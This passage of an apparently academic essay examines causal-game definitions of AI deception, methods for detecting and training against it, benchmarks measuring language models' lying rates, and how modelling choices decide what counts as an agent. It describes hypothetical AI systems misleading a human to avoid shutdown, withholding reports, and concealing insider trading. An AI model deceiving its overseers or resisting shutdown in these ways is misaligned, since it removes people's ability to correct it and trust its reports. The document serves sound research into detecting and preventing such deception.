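In the other example, a tennis umpire whose eyesight is 99 per cent accurate must call balls in or out. The umpire mistakenly sees the hundredth ball land in when it was out, and calls it in. The umpire intends to influence the player, and the player believes the call. But the umpire acts as though the ball was in, and would have called it out if they had known it was out. The umpire therefore believes the call, which rules out deception.

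### A signaller with no beliefs about itself

A signaller that always defends does the same thing whatever it knows about its type, so under the definition of belief it believes neither that it is strong nor that it is weak, even though it observes its type directly. This causes no problem in the war game, because a deceiver only has to lack the false belief and does not have to believe the truth.

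The result is a problem when an agent that ignores the facts makes a mistake. Suppose the shop's software promises delivery by Friday whatever the stock record shows. Most heaters arrive on time, so customers benefit from accepting the promise. One day the record wrongly lists a heater as in stock, and the heater arrives late. The record supported the software's promise, but the software would have made the same promise anyway, so it did not "believe" that the heater would arrive on time, and under the 2023 conditions it deceived the customer. A clerk who promised delivery only when the record showed the heater in stock would have made an honest mistake.

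Fixing outcomes separately in each setting can prevent this. An honest policy would also have promised delivery that day, so guaranteeing the sale in that setting would not make honesty more attractive. Relative to the honest policy, then, the software did not intend that sale. It did intend the sales it made when the record showed no stock, which is when it deceived customers. Here the condition on intention excludes a case that the condition on the deceiver's belief was supposed to exclude.

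Ward and colleagues admit that it may be impossible to identify beliefs and intentions from behaviour, and that a definition that treats belief as all or nothing may be less precise than a measure with degrees. In the war game, the target does best not to attack a defending signaller that is more likely to be strong than weak. A target that is 51 per cent sure the signaller is strong therefore acts the same as one that is 99 per cent sure. Under the definition they have the same belief, although the second target is much further from the truth if the signaller is weak.

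### What the conditions on belief and intention add

An earlier definition does without belief and intention. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, define an *incentive* to deceive. Roughly, the signaller has such an incentive about a variable if three things hold:

- The target would have decided differently if the signaller had not played a best response.
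- This influence would disappear if the target could observe the variable.
- The target's actual behaviour differs from what it would do after observing the variable.

In one example, an AI system is equally likely to be aligned or unaligned with human preferences, and a human can shut it down. The system gains 10 if the human leaves it on and loses 10 if she shuts it down. It also gains 1 for acting according to its type, aligned or unaligned, and loses 1 for acting against it. If the human shuts down any system that refuses to help, an unaligned system gets 10 − 1 = 9 by helping and 1 − 10 = −9 by refusing. It therefore helps, and the human leaves it on. She would shut it down if she knew it was unaligned, so it has an incentive to deceive her.

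The 2022 and 2023 definitions disagree about a system that gains nothing from misleading anybody. In one example, an AI system guards a diamond and earns a reward for accurately predicting its location. It reports its predictions in coordinates too precise for the human to understand, so she does not know whether the diamond is still in the vault. Under the 2022 definition, the system has an incentive to deceive her as a side effect of pursuing accuracy. Under the 2023 definition, it does not deceive her, because its payoff does not depend on what she decides, so it cannot intend to influence her.

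In a third case, an AI system can withhold an intelligence report that it has not read. The report states whether another country is about to launch a nuclear attack. The human wants to launch if there is an attack and not otherwise, while the system wants the human not to launch in either case. Without the report, the human will not launch if an attack is less likely than not, so the system withholds it. The authors suggested that a later definition based on *honesty*, meaning that agents accurately signal what they believe, could exclude this case, because the system does not know what it is hiding.

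The 2023 conditions do not exclude it, however. Suppose the probability of an attack is 0.2, and the system earns 1 if nobody launches and −1 if the human does. Withholding the report earns 1, and revealing it earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. Revealing it would also earn 1 if the human never launched, even when an attack was coming. The system therefore intends to prevent a launch in the setting where an attack is coming. In that setting, the human falsely believes that no attack is coming. The system does not believe this in the required sense, because it would also withhold the report if it knew that an attack was coming. All three conditions hold, although one could object that the system has only withheld information from the human, not deceived her.

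Ward and colleagues contrast honesty with *truthfulness*, which means signalling the facts themselves. Honesty protects people less, because a system could manipulate its own beliefs and so mislead people while remaining honest. Ward and colleagues also prove that the target does best if the signaller is truthful, as long as the signaller affects the target's payoff only through the target's decision. In the war game, the target earns 0.9 when the signaller always defends and would earn 1 if the signaller were honest.

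Later in 2022, *Towards Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, 2022) presented a workshop version of the definition that the 2023 paper develops.

### Checking a policy for deception

Once a game is fully specified, a program can test a policy for deception. In Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, the program takes a game, the agents' policies, a reference policy for the signaller and a proposition. For every setting, it checks whether the signaller intends the target's decision relative to the reference policy, whether each agent believes the proposition, and whether the proposition is true. It reports deception if the three conditions hold together in at least one setting.

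Because the test checks every setting, it finds every case of deception about the given proposition and raises no false alarms, if the model is correct. The war game has only two settings, but a game with twenty independent yes-or-no inputs would have more than a million. For larger problems, Sahbane and colleagues suggest checking a random sample.

Their second game shows that the choice of proposition matters. The signaller sees a number X, which is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and sends a number to the target, which bets on X. Normally the signaller gains if the bet is correct, but one time in ten it gains more if the target bets on the next number up, with 0 following 2. The signaller can report X every time, or report the next number whenever it would gain more from that bet. The second policy is still truthful nine times in ten, so the target does best to bet on the reported number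 under either policy.

If X is 0 and the signaller reports 1, the target falsely believes that X = 1. The signaller does not believe this, because if X were 1 it would report 2. Unlike the signaller in the war game, this one acts on what it knows about X, so it also has a true belief. A program that checks for deception has to test all three values of X, because testing only the proposition "X = 1" would miss a policy that misled the target only when X was 1 or 2. In a realistic game, somebody would have to list in advance everything the target might be wrong about.

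### Training a signaller not to deceive

Sahbane and colleagues compare two ways of preventing a signaller from learning a deceptive policy. *Path-specific objectives* remove the causal path through which the signaller would benefit from deception, by deleting the arrow from its decision to the target's during training. The signaller can then no longer affect whether the target attacks. It can still gain only the reward of 1 for choosing the action that suits its type, so it learns to defend when strong and retreat when weak. In the real game, this honest policy earns 2.8.

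*Shielding* keeps the path but monitors what the signaller learns. Training starts with a policy known to be safe as the reference. Whenever the learner finds a better policy, the program checks it for deception. If the policy passes, the learner adopts it as the new reference.

| Method | War game | Number game |
|---|---|---|
| No precautions | Deceptive, highest payoff | Deceptive, highest payoff |
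| Path-specific objectives | Not deceptive, best honest payoff | Not deceptive, but learns nothing useful |
| Shielding | Not deceptive, best honest payoff | Not deceptive, best honest payoff |

In the number game, the signaller's payoff depends only on the target's bet, so once the path is removed, all reports are equally good for the signaller, and the target receives no information about X. Removing the path also prevents an agent from learning to persuade, teach or coordinate with others. For example, if the shop's engineers cut the link between the software's messages and the customer's decision, the software could not learn to sell by giving good advice.

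Shielding avoids this problem but depends on the reference policy. If a new policy earns no more than the reference, the signaller counts as having no intentions relative to that reference, so the policy passes the check. Suppose being spared were worth only 1 to the signaller in the war game. Always defending and honesty would then both earn 1.9. If the reference were the honest policy, the program would approve always defending, even though that policy would still mislead the target one time in ten. The published experiments are unaffected because the shield only has to judge policies that improve on the reference, but the same program would be unreliable as a general test for misleading behaviour.

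Sahbane and colleagues call their work a proof of concept. Both games have a single step and a target whose policy never changes, and the best policies can be worked out by hand. Nobody knows how reliably shielding leads to good policies in harder problems, or how to obtain a safe policy to start from.

### Belief taken from another conversation

Researchers cannot list every setting that a language model might face, so many try to find out what it believes by asking it instead. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) ask each model about the same fact in two contexts. In one, a prompt pressures the model to say something false, for example by having it write a press statement. In the other, they ask about the fact three times in separate neutral prompts, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers agree, the researchers treat them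 as the model's belief and count the statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicts that belief.

They tested 30 models on 1,500 examples. They list rates of lying for ten of the models, ranging from 26.6 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63 per cent for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate about the facts but tended to lie more. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

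This notion of belief gives a more natural result for a signaller that always defends. If it truthfully answered, when asked in private, that it was weak, that answer would count as its belief, even though its behaviour in the game does not depend on that belief. However, MASK covers only part of what deception requires. It does not check any target's beliefs. The intent to mislead is built into the scenarios, and Ren and colleagues do not test whether a model has it.

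The method also assumes that a belief carries over from one conversation to another. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that this can be wrong. When they told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it kept claiming to be Qwen unless they gave it convincing evidence or used prompts close to a jailbreak. They think the instruction changed what the model believed, which would make its claim honest. After MASK prompts, by contrast, Gemini almost always returned to its own identity when they told it to stop role-playing. A test for acceptance within the conversation could fail to distinguish these cases, because the model acts in line with the prompt in both.

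Role-play also casts doubt on whether a model intends to mislead. In one MASK example, the model plays a secret service agent who has to tell the president whether a facility is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its rigid posture and steady gaze, as if it were writing fiction. When asked who would be likely to send such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. Smith and colleagues admit that asking a model whether a prompt is realistic may itself make the model suspicious.

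As one check on their method, Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o, out of character, whether each of its answers had been true. Its replies agreed with the benchmark's labels in 83.6 per cent of cases. But a later question can create the state it is meant to reveal. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) told two language models to choose one of ten options in secret and reply only "DONE". Every run had the same text up to that point and therefore the same internal state, so no run could contain a choice of its own. Yet when asked afterwards what they had chosen, the models gave answers spread across all ten options. When the prompt had stated a secret choice, they gave that option a probability of about 99.9 per cent. Later answers are therefore informative if the model already had the information, but they cannot show by themselves that it did. This objection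 applies less to facts learned in training, such as those in MASK, than to a choice supposedly made during the conversation.

*Did you lie?* (2026) divides evidence about a model's beliefs into three kinds: its behaviour, its internal activity, and the fact that someone deliberately instilled the belief. The paper does not claim that any one is sufficient alone.

### Belief as a matter of degree

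Other researchers replace acceptance with a number. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, ask models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas. For example, they describe a patient and ask how likely chronic kidney disease is, whether to order a test, and whether to take a bet on the result. They then look for a single number z between 0 and 1 that explains all the answers about a case. For a yes-or-no decision, the probability P that the model acts follows the formula

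log[P/(1 − P)] = a + b · log[z/(1 − z)]

where a and b depend on the question. In effect, each decision has a threshold for z above which the model will probably act.

For the most capable models, a value of z inferred from one group of answers predicted another group well, ranking cases correctly about 80 to 95 per cent of the time. Less capable models were much less predictable. Directly asking strong models for a probability was also a fairly good measure of z.

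Acceptance corresponds to z being above the threshold for a particular decision. Suppose a model puts the probability of kidney disease at 0.4. If missing a case is twice as bad as a needless test, the threshold is 1/3, so a model that follows its instructions orders the test. It declines an even-odds bet that the patient is ill, because the threshold for that decision is 1/2. By the definition of acceptance, it believes that the patient is ill when it orders the test and that the patient is well when it declines the bet. Smolin and Wilder's approach treats these as different uses of the same belief, so they don't contradict each other. However, somebody still has to choose the level of z at which a false belief begins.

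One can also measure how far a message moves the listener. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) represents the listener's belief as a probability for each state of the world s, which changes after a message m according to Bayes' rule:

new belief in s ∝ (probability of sending m in state s) × (old belief in s)

The probability of sending m is the listener's own estimate. In the war game, the result of applying the rule therefore depends on what the target believes about the signaller. If the target trusts the signaller to be honest, seeing it defend raises the probability that it is strong from 0.9 to 1, but if the target knows that the signaller always defends, the probability stays at 0.9. A measure based on how far the belief moved would therefore find no deception in the equilibrium that Ward and colleagues use as their main example.

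*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) asks models to report with each answer how likely it is to be correct and how committed they are to defending it, both as numbers. The gap between the two numbers may accompany deception, but the paper acknowledges that neither number directly establishes what a model believes or whether it would keep its answer when challenged.

### Whether misleading is the reason

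Several definitions for language models leave intention out. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) defines deception as a misrepresentation that can change the recipient's behaviour, typically to the deceiver's benefit. It avoids intention because researchers disagree about whether language models have any. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) likewise requires only that a signal systematically produce false beliefs that lead receivers to act in the signaller's favour. Such definitions are easier to apply and suit a regulator concerned with harm to customers. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) keeps intention, defining deception as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false.

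Ward and colleagues' definition of deception requires intention, but it does not require the deceiver to think about anyone's beliefs. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. This meets all three conditions of the definition, because the dog wants its owner to open the door, the owner falsely believes that it needs the toilet, and the dog, which whines whether or not it needs to go, has no belief about this in the required sense. But the dog may have learned only that whining gets the door opened. Smith and colleagues reserve the term *strategic deception* for cases where an agent acts because of how the action will affect someone's state of mind. They suggest watching what the dog does when the owner is clearly sceptical. If it keeps whining, it is probably acting from habit.

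Shkolnikov runs a similar test on two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The model plays a trading system that has bought shares after an inside tip, and its manager asks whether it had non-public information. In some prompts the manager already knows about the tip, so denying it cannot mislead her. With no payoff at stake, Gemma's preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher when the manager did not know about it than when she did, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. This is evidence that the chance to mislead her contributed to the choice. However, the effect depended heavily on how the question was worded. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen when the question was worded positively, but 8 and 1 when it was worded negatively.

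The experiment measures the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible answers, because a single false answer may be an accident. Language models usually pick their words at random in proportion to such probabilities. In another of Shkolnikov's tests, about one answer in five was false in cases where this random choice could produce a false answer. In some of these, the model had rated the true answer as more likely. A system that flipped one coin to decide whether to trade on a tip and another to decide whether to admit it would trade and deny it a quarter of the time, without any tendency to deceive.

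Shkolnikov also investigated where the strategy came from. Some prompts gave the model a goal and a reason to hide the tip, while others also told it to present the trade as the result of public analysis. This added instruction raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. Shkolnikov concludes that deceptive behaviour does not show that a model invented the strategy. Ward and colleagues' conditions for deception do not require the model to have invented it. If the shop's manager had suggested the false promise, the software would still deceive the customer as long as it made the promise to get the sale.

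## How the choice of variables decides what counts as an agent

Saying that the shop's software deceives a customer assumes that the software is an agent and that its message is a decision. Whether either assumption is right depends on which variables the modeller included in the graph. Kenton and colleagues say this about their own procedure for finding agents. If a model leaves out a payoff, the procedure labels the variables that directly cause it as payoffs instead. If a model leaves out a decision, the procedure labels the variables that the decision directly affects as decisions.

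The example of a mouse on ice shows both effects. Suppose a modeller records the mouse's choice and where it lands, but not the cheese. When the ice changes, the mouse changes its choice and still usually ends up on the right. The model has no other variable that could explain this, so the mouse's position counts as its payoff, as if it liked being on the right for its own sake.

Another modeller records where the mouse lands and whether it finds the cheese, but not its choice. When the cheese moves to the left, the share of trials in which the mouse lands on the right falls from 75 to 25 per cent, so the landing place counts as the decision. It looks like a poor decision, because the mouse finds the cheese only 70 per cent of the time, while an agent that could pick its square directly would find it 90 per cent of the time. The mouse was optimal in the full model, but here the effect of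 the ice is counted as part of its decision.

### The thermometer

Kenton and colleagues illustrate the same point with a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer a factory makes from it, and whether the thermometer reads correctly. Suppose the blueprint carries the code 1 or 2, and the factory prints a Celsius scale for 1 and a Fahrenheit scale for 2. In a country that uses Celsius, the designer writes 1. She would write 2 if the factory swapped its codes, or if the country switched to Fahrenheit.

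| Variables in the model | What the decision adapts to | Decision | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | The factory's codes and the country's scale | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | The country's scale | Thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | The factory's codes | Blueprint | Thermometer |

The full model and the model without the blueprint can differ on whether the thermometer adapts to the country's scale without contradicting each other, because the thermometer's mechanism variable means something different in each. In the full model, it is the factory's rule for turning a code into a scale. When the country switches to Fahrenheit, the designer writes a different code, but the factory's rule stays the same. Without the blueprint, there is no code for a rule to apply to, so the mechanism variable is just the proportion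 of each kind of thermometer that the factory makes, which changes from all Celsius to all Fahrenheit.

In the model without correctness, the thermometer's mechanism is still the factory's rule, but the test of what the designer wants works differently. The test cuts the thermometer off from its effects to see whether she values it for its own sake. In the full model, this means making readings correct or incorrect regardless of the scale, and the designer then stops responding to the factory's codes. In the model without correctness, the thermometer has no effects to cut, so the designer keeps responding to the codes and the thermometer counts as her payoff. Kenton and colleagues find this reasonable, since people speak of a designer choosing a blueprint that will produce the right kind of thermometer.

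The smaller models are reliable only while whatever they leave out stays the same. If the country switches to Fahrenheit, the designer in the model without correctness wants a different thermometer, and nothing in that model explains the change.

### How much of a device's history to include

Calling the thermometer a decision is shorthand, since its designers made the decision before it existed. The same applies to a thermostat. Suppose somebody alters a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat already on the wall will keep switching it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. The thermostat does not adapt, so by the definition of Kenton and colleagues it is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the alteration, they would have built it to switch the heater on when the room is warm. The thermostat together with its design process is therefore an agent, just as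 a trained policy is an agent only in combination with its training.

Two identical objects can therefore get different verdicts. The rock that happens to block a pipe fails the test however far back the model extends, because nobody would have made it larger for a wider pipe. A plug of the same shape passes if the model includes the workshop that cut it to size. An observer cannot tell from the object alone whether it is the rock or the plug.

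For simple devices like the thermostat or the plug, the credit for adapting seems to belong to the designers and the workshop, who were agents anyway, so including them seems to prove little about the devices. This argument is less convincing for a trained policy, because the engineers choose a reward and a training method, and the training finds the policy. Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that creates them.

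Leaving history out can also create the appearance of adaptation. An example is the program with which Kenton and colleagues explain the arrows between mechanisms, which picks an option and receives a reward in each of two rounds. Suppose option A pays 1 with probability a, and option B pays 1 with probability b. The program picks at random in round one. In round two, it repeats its choice if it was paid and switches if it was not. The probability that it picks A in round two is then

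P(A) = a/2 + (1 − b)/2 = 1/2 + (a − b)/2

With a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, the program picks A with probability 0.8. If the experimenter swaps the two values, that probability falls to 0.2.

If the graph contains the choices and rewards of both rounds, the payment probabilities influence the program's later behaviour only through what happened in round one. If the program picked A and was paid, it will pick A again whatever the probabilities are, so there is no direct link from the reward mechanism to the decision rule. The discovery procedure would reject this graph because it does not allow an ordinary event to influence a mechanism.

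Leaving out the events of round one creates the direct link. Kenton and colleagues then merge the mechanisms of the two rounds, so that the reward mechanism is changed in both rounds but the decision rule is observed in round two. The resulting arrow from the reward's mechanism to the decision rule passes the test for a terminal edge. If the choice doesn't affect the payment, then a = b, and the program picks A half the time however large the payments are.

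Merging the rounds is essential because if the experimenter changed the payments in round two only, the program could not detect the change and would not respond. When the rounds are merged, any change also applies in round one, so the program can learn about it from experience.

The program follows one fixed rule, "repeat if rewarded", yet it counts as an adaptive agent when the model leaves out the events the rule responds to. The program stops responding when its choice has no effect, unlike the earlier mouse, which always heads for cheese it can see.

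### What counts as informing a system

Ward and colleagues treat GPT-4 as adaptive because its replies change when the prompt describes a different situation. However, a language model's weights do not change during a conversation, which might suggest that its policy is frozen. In their own graph of the "banana" game, the prompt is also an ordinary variable that GPT-4 observes before it replies, so a new prompt would be a new observation and the policy would stay the same. They admit that it is unclear how far terms like "agent" and "policy" apply to language models.

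Kenton and colleagues' account of human agency supports treating GPT-4 as adaptive. They count humans as agents because humans usually adapt when suitably informed of a change, and they note that ordinary language can inform them. A driver who hears that a bridge is closed and takes another road is also, in a sense, applying a lasting disposition to a new input. If a sentence can inform the driver, it can presumably inform a language model that uses it in the same way. The thermostat has no input that could carry the information that the heater now cools. On this view, a system counts as adaptive if news of a change can reach it and alter what it does, even if its internal settings are frozen.

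Telling a system about a change is different from making the change. When the mouse's cheese moves, the mouse learns this from its own successes and failures. When GPT-4's prompt says that an ambulance is on the way, there is no ambulance, and a real one would affect GPT-4's output only if someone mentioned it in the prompt. So it may be more accurate to say that GPT-4 adapts to the world only together with whoever keeps its prompt up to date, much as the thermostat adapts only together with its designers.

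The shop's engineers could use a sentence in the prompt, rather than retraining, to tell the software that customers cancel late orders. If the software stops making false promises only after retraining, it is an agent with respect to cancellations only when the causal model includes its training. If the sentence is enough to stop the false promises, the finished software may count as an agent even when the causal model leaves out its training.

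The engineers could also check whether the software uses the sentence about cancellations as information about consequences, by adding a statement that nobody will ever read its replies. If its promises still vary with the sentence about cancellations, it is probably reacting to the wording rather than adapting to make a sale. This test roughly imitates cutting a decision off from its effects, and it works only if the software treats what it reads as true.

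A graph can also make it unclear whether an agent observes something when it decides or only knows about it from experience. Suppose a human sometimes overrides a robot's decisions. The robot might see that the human is about to intervene, or it might only know how often this happens. The first case calls for an information link to the decision, and the second for an arrow to the decision rule. Kenton and colleagues point out that Eric Langlois and Tom Everitt, in an earlier paper, drew the robot's policy as if it were an ordinary decision, with an arrow from the override to the policy. Readers could conclude that the robot sees each override coming, although it only knows how overrides work in general.

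### One agent or two

The model's level of detail also affects what counts as an agent. Many learning programs consist of an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which predicts how much reward each action will bring. The action changes the state of the world, and the state determines the reward. Kenton and colleagues model the actor's payoff as Y, the reward the critic predicts for the chosen action. They model the critic's payoff as −(R − Y)², where R is the actual reward, so the critic does best when its prediction is correct.

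Suppose going left earns 3 and going right earns 1. The critic predicts these values, and the actor goes left. Then the experimenter changes the world so that going left earns 0. If she holds the critic's predictions fixed, the actor keeps going left, because it responds only to the predictions. If she lets the critic learn, its prediction for going left falls to 0, and the actor goes right. The discovery procedure identifies two agents because the critic responds to the world, the actor responds to the critic, and they have separate payoffs.

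Neither of these agents has the reward as its payoff, but the program as a whole pursues reward. A coarser graph represents this directly. It leaves out the critic and has a single agent, whose payoff is the reward and whose action affects the reward through the state. Kenton and colleagues call this graph an accurate but less detailed description of the same system.

Jørgensen and colleagues note that this claim came without an argument, and they supply one. They prove that the one-agent model passes their test for a valid simplification of the two-agent model, and that every change in the simple model corresponds to some change in the detailed one. They also prove that the single agent always plays a best response with the reward as its payoff.

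In their version, the critic's task is to predict the reward for each action the actor might take. If the critic only had to be right about the action the actor actually takes, the one-agent model could be wrong. Suppose the critic wrongly predicts 0 for going left in the original world. The actor goes right and earns 1, as predicted. The critic's error doesn't affect its payoff, and the actor has no reason to try going left, so each is playing a best response to the other. A single agent pursuing reward would instead go left and earn 3.

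Another graph treats only the critic as an agent and the action as an ordinary variable with a fixed distribution. According to Kenton and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raised this apparently reasonable model in 2019 as a reason to doubt the analysis of incentives from graphs. The only path from the critic's prediction to its payoff does not pass through the state or the actual reward, so the graphical test for an instrumental control incentive wrongly implies that the system is not trying to influence either. The experimenter can show that the graph is wrong by changing the critic's predictions and observing that the actor's behaviour changes, which would not happen if the action's distribution were fixed.

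Always using the most detailed graph would not help much here. The two-agent graph is correct, but applying the same test to the actor and the critic separately also suggests that neither has an incentive to influence the state. Kenton and colleagues say that the test applies only to a single agent, and that a version for several agents would have to capture their joint influence. Until somebody develops one, the coarser graph gives the more useful answer about what the program is trying to influence.

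Jørgensen and colleagues note that the problem may not be limited to software. The philosopher Thomas Nagel and the computer scientist Marvin Minsky took seriously the idea that a human mind is made up of smaller agents. If it is, agency is not found at any single level of description.

### The argument that agency is always relative

Abel and colleagues turn such cases into a general claim, that one can only ever measure a system's agency relative to a reference frame. Their frame is broader than a choice of variables. They start from a definition due largely to Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour in pursuit of them. They argue that each part requires a choice that the system itself does not settle:

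- **Boundary.** The physicist Niels Bohr observed that a stick in someone's hand can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. For a learning program that uses a neural network, the boundary could enclose the whole network and its random number generator, or only the last few layers. The program's optimal policy can differ depending on which boundary one chooses.
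- **Source of action.** A wall that collapses when a wrecking ball hits it is not the source of its movement, while a bird flapping its wings is. But to find the source of an action one needs a causal model, and the answer then depends on the variables in it. Here the argument relies on Kenton and colleagues.
- **Goals.** Any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a payoff that is always zero fits every system. One needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals, to say which goals are meaningful.
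- **Adaptation.** Somebody has to decide which changes in behaviour count as adapting and which are just a fixed rule responding to new input.

Since agency requires all four, Abel and colleagues conclude that agency is relative too. They describe the argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal definition of frames and a proof to later work.

Even if each of the four conditions depends on the frame, whether a system is an agent might not. If no combination of choices made a rock satisfy all four conditions at once, the rock would not be an agent in any frame. Agency does depend on the frame for a system that satisfies all four under some combination of choices, provided that changing one choice can make a condition fail without affecting the others. The thermostat is such a system, because it adapts to an altered heater only if the frame includes its design process.

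The thermometer is weaker evidence than it may seem for Abel and colleagues' claim that, in some cases, one plausible choice of variables reveals an agent and another shows that there is none. All three models of the thermometer contain an agent, but they differ in which variable is the decision and which is the payoff. A model that includes only the thermometer itself has no agent, but it is a less plausible model of how thermometers come about.

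One could also reply to the argument about boundaries that a different boundary picks out a different thing. A person and a person with a stick can have different abilities without those abilities being relative to an observer. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and say that their case does not rest on boundaries alone.

The point about goals is strongest against an observer who only watches, because experiments rule out many of the goals that passive observation allows. If the broken thermostat still sets the temperature to 20 degrees when this no longer affects the room, it is hard to argue that it was trying to keep the room at 20 degrees. But no experiment can rule out a payoff that is always zero, so we still need some principle for excluding trivial goals. Jørgensen and colleagues accept this dependence openly by defining a variable as an agent only relative to a particular payoff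 and kind of rationality.

### Whether some frames are better than others

Abel and colleagues also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than that agency is relative. A train's speed is relative because it differs when measured from the platform and from another train. But that doesn't make it a matter of opinion, and one can convert one measurement into the other. Similarly, anyone with the full model of the thermometer can work out what each of the smaller models will show. This conversion works in only one direction, because nobody can recover the factory's codes from a model that leaves out the blueprint.

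Some frames also produce false predictions, so choosing a better frame over them is not arbitrary. In the earlier pollution simulation, treating countries as agents led to false predictions when a random citizen decided. The graph in which the critic is the only agent falsely predicts that the actor will ignore the critic. If the mouse's landing place counts as its decision, the mouse should always land where the cheese is more likely to be, but it does so only three-quarters of the time.

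Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame. They suggest that Dennett's view, that it is useful to treat certain systems as agents, could become a principle for selecting the frames with the most predictive or explanatory power. Such a principle would still accept both the one-agent and the two-agent model of the actor and critic, so it would not always select a single frame. Accuracy alone is also not enough. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that a model in which something pursues a constant payoff never makes a false prediction, but only because it predicts nothing of substance.

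*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) instead looks for agency inside the system, in a mechanism by which the system initiates its own actions. It argues that when researchers model agents from the outside, as Kenton and colleagues do, the interpretation may vary with the level of agency the observer assumes. However, it deliberately sets aside how a system might determine its own boundary, so it does not answer the first part of Abel and colleagues' argument.

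*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) likewise argues that behaviour is not enough evidence of agency, because circumstances can prevent a system from doing what it otherwise could, and systems that behave alike can work very differently inside. Internal evidence could reveal that a program contains a separate actor and critic, but this would not make the one-agent model false, because it would still correctly predict what the program does when the rewards change.

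## Whether changing the variables changes who deceives

Deception requires a signaller, a target and a false proposition, and a modeller can change any of them by changing the variables in a graph. The calculations below alter one modelling choice at a time in the published examples to test how much this matters. These calculations do not appear in the papers, but they apply the papers' definitions, and they test intention separately in each setting, as the 2024 definition by Ward and colleagues requires.

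Most of them start from the war game, in which the target attacks only a signaller that retreats. A signaller that always defends earns 2.9 on average, while an honest one earns 2.8. Always defending deceives the target when the signaller is weak.

### An operator behind the signaller

Suppose the signaller is a device with two settings. On "bluff" it always defends, and on "honest" it defends when strong and retreats when weak. An operator picks the setting before she can know whether the device will be strong, and she receives the signaller's original payoffs. Bluffing earns her 2.9 and honesty earns her 2.8, so she picks "bluff".

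By Kenton and colleagues' test, the operator's choice is a decision because she would choose differently if the consequences were different. Being spared is worth 2 in the war game. If it were worth v instead, bluffing would earn her v + 0.9 and honesty 0.9v + 1, so she would switch to "honest" if v fell below 1. The device uses a fixed rule to turn its setting and strength into an action, so it is an ordinary variable.

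When the device is weak, the operator meets all three conditions for deception:

1. She intends the target to hold back. If it were certain to spare a weak device, honesty would earn her 3.0.
2. The target falsely believes that the device is strong.
3. The operator does not believe this. If she knew the device was weak, she would choose "bluff".

The third condition holds because the operator does not count as believing that the device is strong, however she breaks ties. If she knew it was strong, both settings would make it defend and earn her 3, so her choice would depend on her tie-breaking. If she would still choose "bluff", she has no belief about the device's strength in the required sense. If she would choose "honest", she counts as believing that the device is weak, although she knows that nine devices in ten are strong.

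Suppose another modeller leaves the operator out. When an experimenter lowers v from 2 to 1/2, a device that used to defend every time now retreats when it is weak. This change would not occur if the device's action had no effect on anybody's payoff, so the action counts as a decision, and the device deceives the target. As with the thermometer, the two graphs do not contradict each other, because the device's mechanism variable in the smaller graph includes whatever the operator does to it.

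Both graphs give the same results for when the target has a false belief and how much the target loses as a result, but they give different predictions for what happens if the operator retires. In the larger graph, a device left on "bluff" keeps bluffing even if v falls to 1/2. The smaller graph implies that the device would become honest, which is true only while someone is there to change the setting.

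### A device that adapts as well

Suppose instead that the device learns for itself and that the operator's setting is only an instruction it can follow or ignore. Who deceives the target then depends on how the graph represents the device's payoff.

| Payoffs of the operator and the device | Agents on the signaller's side | Who deceives the target |
|---|---|---|
| They share one payoff variable | One, with two decisions | The operator and the device together |
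| Each has its own payoff variable, with the same values as before | Two | The device |
| The operator's payoff is as before, but the device earns 1 for following the instruction | Two | The operator |

When the operator and the device share a payoff variable, terminal edges connect that variable to both of their decisions, so the procedure merges the two into one agent, as it does with the human and the robot in the assistance game.

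Using two payoff variables prevents the merger, even if they always take the same value. The device then does best by defending no matter what the operator tells it, so the operator earns 2.9 from either instruction. Since "honest" would be just as good for her even without any outcome being guaranteed, she intends nothing by choosing "bluff". She told the device to mislead the target, but by the definition she is not a deceiver, because the device would have misled the target anyway.

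An experimenter can investigate whether the device has a payoff separate from the operator's. She could stop rewarding the device for being spared while the operator continues to benefit. If the device then stops bluffing, it was responding to its own payoff. If no experiment can change one payoff without changing the other, there is little reason to draw them separately.

A device whose payoff depends only on obeying its operator cannot intend the target's decision, because no path leads from that decision to the device's payoff. The device bluffs because the operator told it to, and the operator is the only deceiver.

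Whether a language model trained to follow instructions ever deceives anybody on its own account depends on the instruction. The shop's manager asked for sales, not for false promises. If the software is rewarded for doing what the manager asked, it is rewarded only when the customer buys, so its payoff depends on the customer's decision. If the manager had instead told it to send a particular false message, the software could follow the instruction whether or not anybody believed the message, and its payoff would not depend on the customer's decision.

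### A target that hedges

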